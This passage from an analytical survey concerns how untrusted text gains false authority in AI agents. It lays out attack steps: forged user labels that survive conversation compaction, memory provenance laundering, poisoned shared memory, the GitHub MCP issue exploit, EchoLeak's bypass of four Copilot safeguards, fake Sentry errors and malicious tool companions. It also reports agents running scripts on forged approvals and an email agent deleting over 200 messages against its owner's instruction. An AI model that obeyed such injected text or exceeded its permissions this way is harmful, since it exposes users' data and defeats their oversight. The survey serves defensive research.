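Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It needs access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide. For these closed models, it can run the recorded text through an open model instead. When the researchers treated each of their four models as closed and used another to read its calls, average accuracy barely changed.

### The agent experiment

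Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on an agent running Qwen3-8B. They replayed AgentDojo attacks and examined 120 steps where the agent called tools, this time calibrating for a miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. The researchers then applied a rule that blocks any call with side effects, such as sending a message, if it carries an untrusted label. The rule blocked all 34 calls that would have carried out an attack.

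Joining all the labels would also have stopped those 34 calls, so Sightline's advantage here is that it used fewer unnecessary labels. The test can't show much about rare failures, because even if each attack had an independent 8% chance of getting through, all 34 would still fail about one time in 17. Three competing methods let through an average of one call or fewer when only the injected text counted as untrusted, so the experiment barely separates the methods on security.

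### A miss rate against an attacker

A 1% miss rate would be useful to a company that wants to know which of its programs pass web data to its payment system, because nobody is choosing the data to fool the analysis and past calls are a reasonable guide to future ones. An attacker, however, has no reason to send data that resembles the calibration examples. Xu and colleagues state their assumption that new data will resemble those examples, and their results hold up when they calibrate on one collection of software and test on another. But nobody designed the second collection to cause misses.

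The agent experiment doesn't settle this either. The researchers calibrated Sightline on some AgentDojo episodes and tested it on others, so the attacks resembled the calibration data by design, and none had been written to evade Sightline. An attacker who has the scoring model could privately try many versions of a web page and publish one that influences the agent but scores below the threshold. The miss rate for that page could be close to 100%, and the attacker could keep reusing it.

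Misses can also be concentrated in certain cases, which an average doesn't show. In a separate analysis with a 5% miss rate, Sightline missed 10.1% of the real flows in the 20% of cases where the model was most confident. An attacker could aim for short, predictable outputs of that kind. Setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence kept every group's miss rate below a 1% target, while only slightly reducing the number of labels removed. But an attacker could look for another group with a high miss rate that nobody had calibrated for.

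Some evidence suggests that evasion would be hard. In 476 test outputs, the model copied a planted name, word, number or web address exactly, and Sightline kept the label every time. An attacker who wants an agent to copy an account number would have to get the model to use the digits without producing the usual pattern of attention. It is still an open question whether carefully chosen text can do this, so the calibrated miss rate is not a sound basis for releasing payments.

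Sightline would be safer as the screener in a system like RTBAS. The agent would draft its next call, Sightline would score the inputs, and the system would hide any untrusted ones that seemed irrelevant before the agent rewrote the call. If Sightline missed a real flow, the agent would lose some information, but the stranger's text could not supply any part of the final call. In the Harlow case, the draft payment would depend on the note. If the note still had its untrusted label, so would the payment, and the system would prompt the employee to confirm it.

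## Summaries and memory that turn outside text into user instructions

Agents regularly have a model summarize old text, either to keep a long conversation going or to remember something for a later one. Summarizing can remove the untrusted label from the agent's note about Harlow, and in some systems it also attributes a stranger's words to the user.

### Compaction in coding agents

When an agent's conversation outgrows the context window, the program running the agent *compacts* the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. From then on, the program sends the model only the shorter version, so anything left out can't reach the model again in that session (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Some agents compact earlier because models tend to perform worse as their context fills up.

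Coding agents read many files and run many commands, so they compact often. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses recorded coding sessions, reports averages of 4.16 compactions for OpenAI's Codex and 2.28 for Claude. Tool calls triggered 82.5% of Codex's compactions, so most happened while the agent was working rather than in response to a new user message.

Coding agents differ in how they compact conversations. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of their source code, reports that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI have a model summarize the conversation when it reaches a certain length. OpenCode first removes tool results older than the latest 40,000 tokens. Cline leaves the timing of the summary to the model.

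### Typed roles and written labels

When passing a conversation to a model to summarise, some programs keep the roles *typed*, meaning each message stays a separate record with one field for its role and another for its text. A web page goes into the text field of a tool message, and nothing on the page can change the role field. The model still receives one sequence of tokens, but special tokens mark the roles, and ordinary text normally can't produce them.

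Other programs *flatten* the conversation. They join all the messages into one string and write a plain-text label, such as the word "user", in front of each. If a web page contains the same label followed by a sentence, that sentence looks exactly like a message from the user. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, describes an attack that uses this:

1. The attacker publishes a page containing a forged user label and a claim that the user has already approved a certain command.
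2. The agent fetches the page, and the program correctly records it as a tool result.
3. When the program later flattens the conversation, it discards the role fields and leaves the forged label as it is.
4. The summarising model, whose job includes recording the user's instructions, lists the approval among them.
5. The program discards the original messages and gives the agent the summary as a user message.

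The attack can succeed even when the summarising model works correctly, because the model only has to copy accurately what looks like an instruction from the user. The bug resembles SQL injection, with a forged role label in place of a database command.

The attack combines forgery with laundering. At first the program's record contradicts the line's forged label, but compaction destroys that record and gives the line the user's authority.

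### Results for nine coding agents

Dabirsiaghi planted the same forged approval in conversations for nine coding agents, then had three frontier models summarise the conversations using each agent's real prompt and way of passing on messages. Each model wrote five summaries per agent. A summary counted as laundered if it presented the approval as the user's own and gave no other source.

| Agent | Roles | Laundered summaries |
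|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | Flattened | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed | 0 of 15 each |

The typed agents often kept the command in their summaries too, but described it as something a document had contained. A language model judged the summaries, and a second model from a different family agreed with the first on all 18 summaries it checked.

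Another test measured the effect of the label alone. Under pi's summarising prompt, the forged approval became a user instruction 87% of the time with the label and 6% of the time without it. The choice of model mattered much less. On a larger set of test texts, pi's rate was between 67% and 69% with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu.

The forged line reached the summary as a user instruction in all three attempts at every conversation length tested, up to about 908,000 tokens. Further compaction didn't remove it. Dabirsiaghi compacted 18 of pi's conversations five times each, and none of the verdicts changed.

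Agents also obeyed these false memories. In one experiment, the summary included an instruction not to touch a directory where the task required a change. The agent planned to avoid the directory in 98% of cases when the user had really given the instruction and in 92% when it came from a forged message. An attacker could use this to keep a reviewing agent away from a file with a backdoor.

### From a false approval to a command

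Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack on the real pi program. A scripted user asked why a project's tests were failing and told the agent to fetch a set-up guide. The guide recommended running a script from the same website. In half of the sessions, the guide also contained the forged approval, which was the only difference between the two versions.

The agent normally inspected the script and refused to run it. The user then started a compaction and asked what came next. With the forged line, the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. Without it, the agent refused in all five sessions counted. A sixth was excluded because the agent had already run the script before the compaction.

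One summary kept the agent's reasons for refusing to run the script, including that it used an unencrypted connection and downloaded a program, but added that the user had now approved the script. The agent ran it two seconds after the user's next message.

The rate of about 50% is a rough estimate. If the forged line had no effect, all three executions would still fall in the group with the line by chance about one time in eight. The figures also come from the follow-up question that separated the two groups most clearly. When the user only typed "ok", the agent never ran the script. When the user wanted the tests to pass that night, it sometimes ran the script even without the forged line. Dabirsiaghi's account is inconsistent about whether all three summaries attributed the approval to the user.

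Staged tests with a simpler agent support the same mechanism. Given a forged approval, the agent ran the command in five of five attempts in short conversations, but in only two of five at about 263,000 tokens. It ran the command equally often when the user's approval was genuine, so the drop didn't come from detecting the forgery. With no approval, it never ran the command.

The agent's earlier refusal was a much better defence when the summary kept it. Dabirsiaghi put a detailed refusal into the conversation and tried several forgeries against it, including invented evidence that the script was safe. The agent ran the command in one of 40 attempts. All these tests used a harmless command, and in live testing the agent never ran one that would have stolen credentials.

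### Two remedies for forged labels

The simpler remedy is to *escape* the labels. Before flattening the conversation, the program alters any text in a tool result that looks like a role label, so the summarising model can't treat it as a real one. Dabirsiaghi didn't test this fix directly, but expects it to lower the rate to the level found without a forged label.

The other remedy checks the finished summary. The program still has the user's real messages in memory, so it can compare them with every statement that the summary attributes to the user. If a statement resembles untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user typed, the program marks it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, this check caught 77% of laundered statements and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly marked 9%. Requiring an exact match with a user message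 caught nearly all laundered statements, but it wrongly marked at least 72% of legitimate ones, because good summaries paraphrase the user's words.

Both remedies are implemented in code, whereas instructing the summarising model to ignore commands in the history stopped only about 13% of laundering with a Claude model and 25% with a GPT model. The 77% figure may not hold against an attacker who imitates the user's wording, a case nobody has tested. The legitimate statements also came from only four conversations.

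### Web text that becomes user history

Compaction changes what an agent remembers within a session, while long-term memory affects later sessions too. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, a test that changes a claim's source but not the claim itself. In this test, direct evidence from the user can authorise an action, but evidence from a tool can't. Each memory comes in two versions, one with the source and one without. For Harlow, the first might record that an unsigned web page listed the account, while the second, like the agent's note, might record only that Harlow uses it.

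A memory can also record the wrong source for its content. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe a web page that recommends a workflow for setting up monitoring. The model that writes the agent's memory records this as the user's workflow. When the user later asks for help with monitoring, the agent finds what looks like the user's routine. The model creates the false attribution when it rewrites the text, so the page doesn't need a forged role label.

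In their experiments, the agent reads untrusted content during one task and saves a memory, then retrieves the memory during another task that could lead to a harmful action. They measured two things:

- The *laundering rate* is the share of cases in which the memory presents outside content as the user's history, workflow or confirmation.
- The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the unauthorised action.

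In tests of memories from six open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the laundering rate across 96 malicious scenarios based on AgentDojo was between 0.958 and 1.000, depending on the model. The attack success rate was between 0.052 and 0.490. With two of the models, about 19 in 20 attacks failed, yet nearly every memory misrepresented its source. A security test that counted only harmful actions would have missed those memories, which remain in storage for later tasks. However, the models were small and were not instructed to keep track of sources.

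### The memory firewall

Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose a *Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall*, or PPMF. Its main rule applies to each claim in a memory:

authority of the claim ≤ lowest authority of any source that supports it

This is Denning's join applied to individual claims, so one line from a web page doesn't have to lower the authority of everything saved with it. PPMF ranks sources, from lowest to highest, as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If a trusted tool returns outside content, that content keeps its external rank.

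As in Louck's design, rank depends on the channel, not the wording, so writing "the user confirmed this" in a memory does not raise its rank. The surrounding software assigns the ranks and can raise one only after recording a confirmation for the same user, target and kind of action.

Before the agent makes a tool call, PPMF looks for the memories that the call's details came from. It uses explicit references to memories if there are any, and otherwise checks memories for matching items such as web addresses and account numbers. If several memories match, PPMF uses the trust level of the least trusted one. An external source is enough for reading or searching, opening a saved workflow requires user history, and sending, deleting, buying or changing a password requires the user's confirmation.

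In the Harlow case, the account number in the payment order would match the one in the agent's note, which would have external rank. PPMF would hold the payment until the employee confirmed that account. Confirming something unrelated, such as Harlow's phone number, wouldn't release the payment.

PPMF let through none of 629 malicious actions in scenarios based on AgentDojo logs, whereas a filter that examined the memories' text let through about 52%. PPMF's result largely follows from its design. The tests gave it correct source labels, and its rule forbids external sources from authorising those actions. The tests with faulty metadata are therefore more informative:

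| Fault in the metadata | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels too low | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing metadata makes PPMF less useful but not less safe, because PPMF treats an unknown source as the least trusted kind. Wrong metadata lets attacks through at about the rate the errors occur. An attacker who could choose which confirmations to forge would succeed more often than these random errors suggest.

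Recording the source only in the memory's text didn't stop the attacks. In one set of 30 attacks, 26 succeeded with ordinary memories, and 29 succeeded when the memories included their sources but nothing checked the agent's actions.

### Lost warnings without an attacker

A claim can gain authority even if nobody is trying to deceive the agent. In tests in *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026), a planning agent states that an action is authorised in a report marked "unverified". Another model then shortens the report for the next part of the system. If it keeps the claim but drops the mark, the next reader sees only an unqualified statement that the action is authorised.

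Hu examined 60 summaries by five open models and 250 memory notes, also by five models. Two stronger models classified each text by whether it had preserved, weakened or lost the warning. A paraphrased warning counted as preserved if it still made clear that nobody had verified the claim.

The summaries lost the warning in 10% to 13% of cases, depending on the judge. Most of these cases came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost it in five to seven of its 12 summaries, while three of the other models never lost it. The memory notes lost it much more often, from 36% of the time for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the warning, many of the models Hu used as safety monitors were much more likely to approve risky actions.

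A summary can also keep a warning but put it where it has little effect. Some summaries stated the authorisation first and added at the end that verification wasn't available, without making clear what this referred to. Hu recommends storing the claim's status in a separate field attached to it, much as PPMF stores a source's rank, but didn't build or test such a system.

### False permissions in an agent's own memory

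Permissions change, so they are harder to remember than single facts. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, mention an email agent whose context was compacted in February 2026. The compaction removed its owner's instruction to ask before acting, and the agent then deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

Their benchmark, EAL-Bench, measures such errors when no attacker is present. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages and keeps a memory of who may do what. Another, the executor, receives a request and can consult only this memory. A hidden ledger determines which permissions actually apply.

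In one scenario, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. A manager later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", which describes the caterer but grants no permission. The writer still adds refreshments to the buyer's permission, and the executor orders $6,000 of refreshments.

When writers updated a structured memory after each batch of messages, they created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. The executors acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. With correct memories in place of the faulty ones, they took the unauthorised action in only one of 390 trials. The executors were thus following their memory correctly, so making them more obedient wouldn't have helped.

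Executors carried out an average of 0.8% of unauthorised requests when writers of structured memories read the whole history at once, compared with 27.7% when writers updated their memory step by step. A writer that works step by step sees only its old memory and the new messages, so it can't check an earlier mistake against the original text.

Cerruti and colleagues found two main causes. In purchasing and finance, writers mostly mistook descriptions or repeated statements for new permissions. In cybersecurity, the system often rejected a badly formed update and kept the old memory, so a permission stayed active after someone had withdrawn it.

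Each repair had drawbacks. Deleting permissions whose sources included anyone not entitled to grant them reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2% because many genuine permissions also cited a colleague and were deleted. Telling writers to record only permissions from authorised people helped in purchasing and finance, but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, where it led to more rejected updates. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three batches reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3% on average without blocking more legitimate ones, but it required up to three times as much input, and in one test the errors returned after two ordinary updates.

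Agents can also launder their own statements. When the researchers added the executor's action log to the history, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log entries, compared with four in a control group. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the agents also refused legitimate requests more often.

### Shared memory and the wrong diagnosis

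If several agents share a memory, one document can influence all of them. *The Misattribution Gap*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), describes a company whose agents prepare reports for its board. An attacker uploads a document that looks like a compliance policy and calls for customer numbers in the reports, against the company's real rules. It then passes through four steps, which the paper calls the Trust Laundering Chain:

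1. **Write.** The safety filters find nothing wrong with the document, because it reads like an ordinary policy.
2. **Store.** The memory system saves it without recording who supplied it.
3. **Retrieve.** In later sessions, the agents' searches return it alongside the company's real policies.
4. **Comply.** The agents follow it and put customer numbers in the report.

The agents' reports also go back into the shared memory, where they can reinforce the false policy. In 59 of 65 test cases, the agent cited the planted document as its authority in its written reasoning.

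The company sees only that its agents have broken the rules and may conclude that the model is faulty. If it retrains the model but leaves the document in place, the problem returns. Ahad and colleagues argue that existing tools encourage this mistake, and report that the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 of their cases. But only one of the three methods they tested gave that result. Another identified the model in 32 cases and the memory in 32, and the third returned "ambiguous" every time.

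The paper also offers a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a planted document from a faulty model. The proof compares session logs, which could look the same in both cases. But an auditor who can rerun the agents can tell the cases apart by giving the same model the same requests without the suspicious document. The paper's own diagnostic method does this, removing documents one at a time until the harm stops. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

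Labels could prevent the problem earlier, but only if they last beyond one session. FIDES, the labelling system from the comparison with NeuroTaint, lost its label in 101 of 110 tests when a document passed through memory into a new session. Saving the label with the document and removing certain instructions from external documents blocked 107 of 110 attacks. However, an agent can still read an external document and write a summary that the system saves as internal, which is how the note about Harlow would get a clean label.

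### Whether the model or the code is at fault

Dabirsiaghi blames compaction laundering on the code around the model. The evidence for this is convincing in the case of forged labels, where the same models laundered the approval in 87% to 100% of summaries of flattened conversations and in none of the summaries of typed ones. Once a program has written a stranger's words and the user's in the same format, even a perfect model may be unable to tell them apart.

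Hu's results suggest that whether a model preserves a warning also depends on how the system uses the model. Llama-3.1-8B kept the warning in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 45 of 50 memory notes. The comparison isn't exact, because the texts differed.

The summarising model is also partly responsible. Typed roles show it where each message came from, but its summary is ordinary text, so the sources are lost unless the model includes them. In EAL-Bench, a writer that turns a purchasing record into a permission has misread a source it could see. With the same code, the average rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 6.6% with the best writer to 23.0% with the worst.

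Developers can keep roles typed and store each claim's origin in a field the model can't edit, without waiting for better models. This would have kept the untrusted label on the Harlow note, as long as the software gave the note the web page's rank rather than the rank of the agent that wrote it. It wouldn't have stopped every error in EAL-Bench, because a memory can have the right manager but the wrong limit.

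## Trusted tools and services that relay untrusted text

An agent can receive a stranger's text from a tool that its own company runs, even if no summary or memory changes the text. Suppose the company in the Harlow case has a help desk where suppliers file tickets through a public web form. A stranger files a ticket saying that Harlow has changed banks and giving a new account number. When the purchasing agent searches the help desk for Harlow, the software returns this ticket alongside entries written by the company's own staff.

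### Company tools that outsiders can write to

A company trusts its own help desk because its administrators chose the software and decide who can sign in. But a ticket's description field has to accept text from strangers so that new suppliers can use the help desk. Calendars, public bug trackers and error logs have similar fields. For example, anyone who knows an employee's email address can send an invitation, and its description may appear in the employee's calendar.

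Signing in to such a tool shows who requested the text, but not who wrote it. The software company Redpanda offers a connector to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other programs. Every request runs as the signed-in user, so a company can see who asked for a report. Redpanda warns that the connector forwards a report's tags verbatim, including any user-supplied values they contain.

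Many agents reach such tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to databases, websites, files and other services, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. A program called an MCP server offers the agent tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the values it needs. The model reads the descriptions to choose a tool, and the server carries out the call and returns the result. Both the descriptions and the results go into the model's context.

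Willison objects that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A single server can provide all three. Willison describes such an attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes work-tracking software. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee later has an agent process it. The agent follows the instructions using the employee's access and can post internal data in a reply that the outsider can read.

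### A public issue on GitHub

Anybody can report a problem with a public project on GitHub by opening an *issue*. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how an issue can expose private data. The security company's researchers set up an account with a public repository, containing a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker opened an issue on the public repository that contained instructions for an agent.
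2. The account's owner asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.
3. The agent fetched the issues through GitHub's official MCP server and followed the instructions.
4. It read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one, where anybody could read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

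GitHub still had a record of who wrote the issue, but that origin was in effect lost when the text reached the agent as a result from the owner's account. Nothing after that point used the author's identity to limit what the text could make the agent do. GitHub's permission check passed because the server acts with the owner's rights, and the owner may read the private repositories. Claude Desktop, the program running the agent, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

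Invariant Labs does not consider this a flaw in the server's code, and argues that GitHub can't fix it alone. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. This would have stopped the agent from moving from the public repository to the private ones, whatever the model tried to do. It would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories. An agent with long-term memory could still carry private data into its next session, when the rule resets and the agent can access a different repository.

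In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, and blocking any call that contains one. It acknowledges that this doesn't stop other leaks, and a salary or a plan to move abroad would presumably get through. In December, GitHub (2025) added two protections against untrusted text. The server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text by default, but this doesn't stop instructions written in plain view. An optional *lockdown mode* withholds issues and comments in public repositories unless their authors have push access, meaning permission to change the code.

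Lockdown mode is the more relevant change because it uses the author's identity, which GitHub already had. GitHub presents it as protection against both misleading and malicious content, so it covers false facts as well as planted instructions. However, an agent in this mode can no longer read bug reports from ordinary users, which are much of the reason for having a public issue tracker. The mode also depends on correctly identifying who has push access. Aikido (2026) reported that versions of the server up to 1.0.2 could get this wrong and let an outsider's text through, which version 1.0.3 fixed. GitHub later introduced integrity labels.

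### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats and giving the model whatever seems relevant. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs emailed an employee instructions that made Copilot send out private data. The employee didn't have to click anything, only ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each.

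The email got past four safeguards:

1. Microsoft had a classifier to detect instructions aimed at Copilot. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
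3. The address was for an image, which a browser loads automatically. Copilot's page allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and had a service that would fetch other addresses. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the data in it.
4. Copilot usually cites the documents it has used. The email told its recipient not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

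The mail system identified the email as external, but once Copilot combined the email's text with internal files in one context, its origin no longer affected how it was treated. On the way out, the browser checked the domain it was about to contact, which was Microsoft's, but the attacker's address was inside the request. Microsoft's mail servers had a similar role in the forged State Department emails.

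Ravia describes Copilot as, in effect, a confused deputy. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, saying it had no evidence of real attacks. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content. This blocks one way to leak data, but the approved domain suggests there may be many others. Microsoft also reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some settings. That restriction is based on where the text comes from, but it also stops Copilot from using a genuine email from a supplier.

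Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. Willison lists earlier demonstrations against ChatGPT, Slack and others, so it is more defensible to claim only, as Ravia does, that EchoLeak was the first such attack in a widely used product to need no particular action from the user.

### Fake error reports in Sentry

Sentry's customers put a key in their websites' code so that visitors' browsers can send error reports to Sentry. The key is public by design, because it lets people submit reports but not read them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which somebody uses such a key to submit a fake error containing instructions. When a developer asks a coding agent to look into recent errors, the agent fetches the fake one through MCP and runs the attacker's command on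 the developer's computer.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations that an attacker could have targeted with this attack, which is not a count of actual break-ins. In controlled tests, it saw more than 100 agents act on fake errors.

Sentry can't recover a report's origin as easily as GitHub could, because genuine and fake errors both arrive from an unknown browser with a valid key. Anyone on the internet could have sent the report, but the agent can't tell this when it receives the report from the company's own Sentry account. Every permission check passes because anyone with the key may submit reports, the developer may read them, and the agent may run commands.

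According to Tenet, as quoted by Forkast, agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. This counts against one of Reddy and Gujral's proposals for Copilot, which is to put tags around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. Tags might work better than a general warning, but they would still depend on the model complying.

*Agentjacking* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sentry responded on 3 June by blocking one string. Sentry called the underlying problem "technically not defensible" at the point where reports arrive, and left it to model vendors and agent developers. Sentry is right that it can't sort honest strangers from dishonest ones, and an attacker can get around the filter by changing the wording. But the server that passes reports to agents could label each report's text as coming from an unauthenticated sender, and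 the agent's program could then refuse to run commands based on that text.

A read-only connector like Redpanda's wouldn't prevent the attack, because the harmful command runs on the developer's computer and changes nothing in Sentry. SC Media reports more relevant advice from researchers, who say companies should check which tool results outsiders can influence, such as errors, logs and tickets, and never let a tool's output determine which commands run.

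### Tools that tamper with other tools

GitHub's server and Sentry passed on what they had received, but a tool can also be malicious itself. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) studies malicious tools that attack the other tools an agent uses. It assumes that a developer has already installed the malicious tool, which is plausible because developers often import tools in bundles and public collections do little to vet them.

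The attack relies on tool descriptions. For example, one YouTube search tool needs its input as a comma-separated list. Li and colleagues wrote a second tool, described as preparing such lists, and agents called it just before the search. It could then change a search for a politician into a search for a scandal about that politician, which they call *polluting*. A malicious tool can also run after a legitimate one. One tool, described as checking financial data, raised a reported share price by 10% before the agent passed it on to the user.

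In *harvesting*, the malicious tool collects data instead. It can't read other tools' results directly, so it requests them from the agent as inputs. One tool, presented as a location checker, listed the user's current address as a required input, and the agent supplied it.

The YouTube example is trust laundering even though the last tool works correctly. That tool returns real search results, but for a query that a malicious tool supplied. A system that labels results only by the tool that returned them would mark these as trusted. Denning's join would also give them the malicious tool's label, because they depend on its query.

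Li and colleagues built an analyser called Chord, which attacks a tool automatically in three stages:

1. The *Hijacker* writes sample requests for the tool and creates two malicious companions, one to run before it and one to run after. It tests each companion on five requests, restarting the agent each time. If fewer than three attempts succeed, it rewrites the companion's description and tries again.
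2. The *Harvester* makes the companion request data connected with the tool, and checks over five rounds whether the agent hands it over.
3. The *Polluter* makes the companion alter the tool's input or output, and checks over five rounds whether the change gets through.

The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. After leaving out tools that needed paid accounts or complicated setup, they could run 66.

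| Successful attack | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | Total (66 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Harvesting | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Polluting | 22 | 23 | 45 |

A tool counted as susceptible if an attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds with either companion, so the totals include some tools that an attacker could exploit only occasionally. But for at least half of the hijacked tools in each framework, the companion that ran first succeeded every time. The 66 tools were the easiest to set up, so they may not represent the whole collection.

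Existing defences made little difference. In a sample of ten susceptible tools, hijacking by a companion that ran first succeeded 78% of the time without a defence and 60% to 77% of the time with each of four defences. Harvesting succeeded 49% of the time without a defence and 50% to 59% with one. Li and colleagues explain that these defences mostly look for text that doesn't belong in the task, whereas a companion's output looks like a normal part of it.

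More capable models were easier to hijack in this way. Hijacks by a companion that ran first succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS-120B and 26% with the smaller Llama-4-Scout. Llama's rate was lower partly because it often produced invalid tool calls. The trend may not hold for current agents, since only three models were tested and all are now old.

### Tools that behave well at first

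Testing a tool before installing it doesn't help if the tool changes later. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with an MCP server that offered a random fact of the day, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). It ran alongside a genuine WhatsApp server. The random-fact server later changed its tool's description to include instructions about using WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. Approval prompts gave no protection because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

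An agent's program could store a hash of each description and ask for approval again when the description changes, much as a project can refer to a build tool by its hash. This would have caught the WhatsApp attack. Li and colleagues also describe tools whose code changes on the owner's server while the description stays the same, which this check would miss.

Criminals have used a similar approach to get a tool accepted. In February 2026 a group known as SmartLoader placed in a legitimate registry a malicious copy of an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a fitness tracker. UpGuard reports that the group had spent three months creating fake GitHub accounts and copying projects between them to look like an active community. The malicious copy did everything the real server did, but it also stole passwords.

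A patient attacker could make a tool cause harm only during certain tasks. Suppose the purchasing agent uses an outside service to look up suppliers' bank details. The service returns the right account for months, and substitutes the attacker's only when the agent is about to pay a large invoice. Until then, the service would pass every test, and each correct answer would give the company more reason to rely on it. Reviewing the tool's description or its individual answers wouldn't reveal the problem. The company needs a check on the payment itself that considers which details came only from this service.

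### Whether a tool adds any justification

In several of these cases, text carried more weight because a tool had returned it. Romanchuk and Bondar's paper on semantic laundering argues that this is a mistake, whether or not there is an attacker. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A claim has *warrant*, or justification, if accepted rules of inference connect it to observations.
2. A step increases a claim's warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm.
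3. Passing a claim through a tool's interface does neither of these by itself.
4. A claim therefore gains no warrant merely by coming back from a tool.
5. Common agent frameworks treat every tool result as an observation.
6. In such a framework, a claim with weak warrant can go into a tool and come out with strong warrant, although nothing has been added to support it.

Romanchuk and Bondar support the fifth step, which is about existing software, with sample code and descriptions of frameworks such as LangChain, not with a survey. Whether the argument holds for a particular tool depends mostly on the second step.

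A calculator easily qualifies as a trusted tool because it applies a validated rule. If an invoice lists 48 fittings at £12.50 each, the calculator correctly gives a total of £600, but it doesn't check the price. If the £12.50 came from a stranger's page, the total is no more reliable than that page. In their category for such programs, Romanchuk and Bondar assume that the inputs are observations, so a system that classified the calculator once and then trusted all its results would launder any numbers a model typed into it.

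A database lookup, like a visit to a web page, shows only that an entry exists. Whether the entry is good evidence for its content depends on who could have written it. A supplier register that only the finance clerk can edit is good evidence of Harlow's account number. The help desk, GitHub's issues and Sentry's error reports are also databases, but outsiders can write to them. Romanchuk and Bondar's classification would count all three as observers of the world, so it would not have prevented any of the three attacks. If the agent itself wrote the entry, reading it back adds no support. Louck treats this case formally.

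The argument applies most clearly to a second model used as an "expert." Suppose the purchasing agent shows its note to a stronger model, which replies that the account looks genuine. Both models have only the note. The second might notice an inconsistency that the first missed, such as a bank code from the wrong country, but its approval isn't based on any new information about Harlow's account. If the second model searches the company's files and finds a signed contract with the same account number, the contract supports the claim, and the agent should record the contract as the source instead of the model's opinion.

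Romanchuk and Bondar go further and claim that circular justification is inevitable under their assumptions. In their proof, a model uses a second model's answer, recorded as an observation, to decide how far to trust its own earlier claim. This shows only that circular justification can occur in their framework. An agent that used only thermometers and calculators would never produce it. The proof also treats two models as a single kind of process, even if they were trained differently and make different mistakes.

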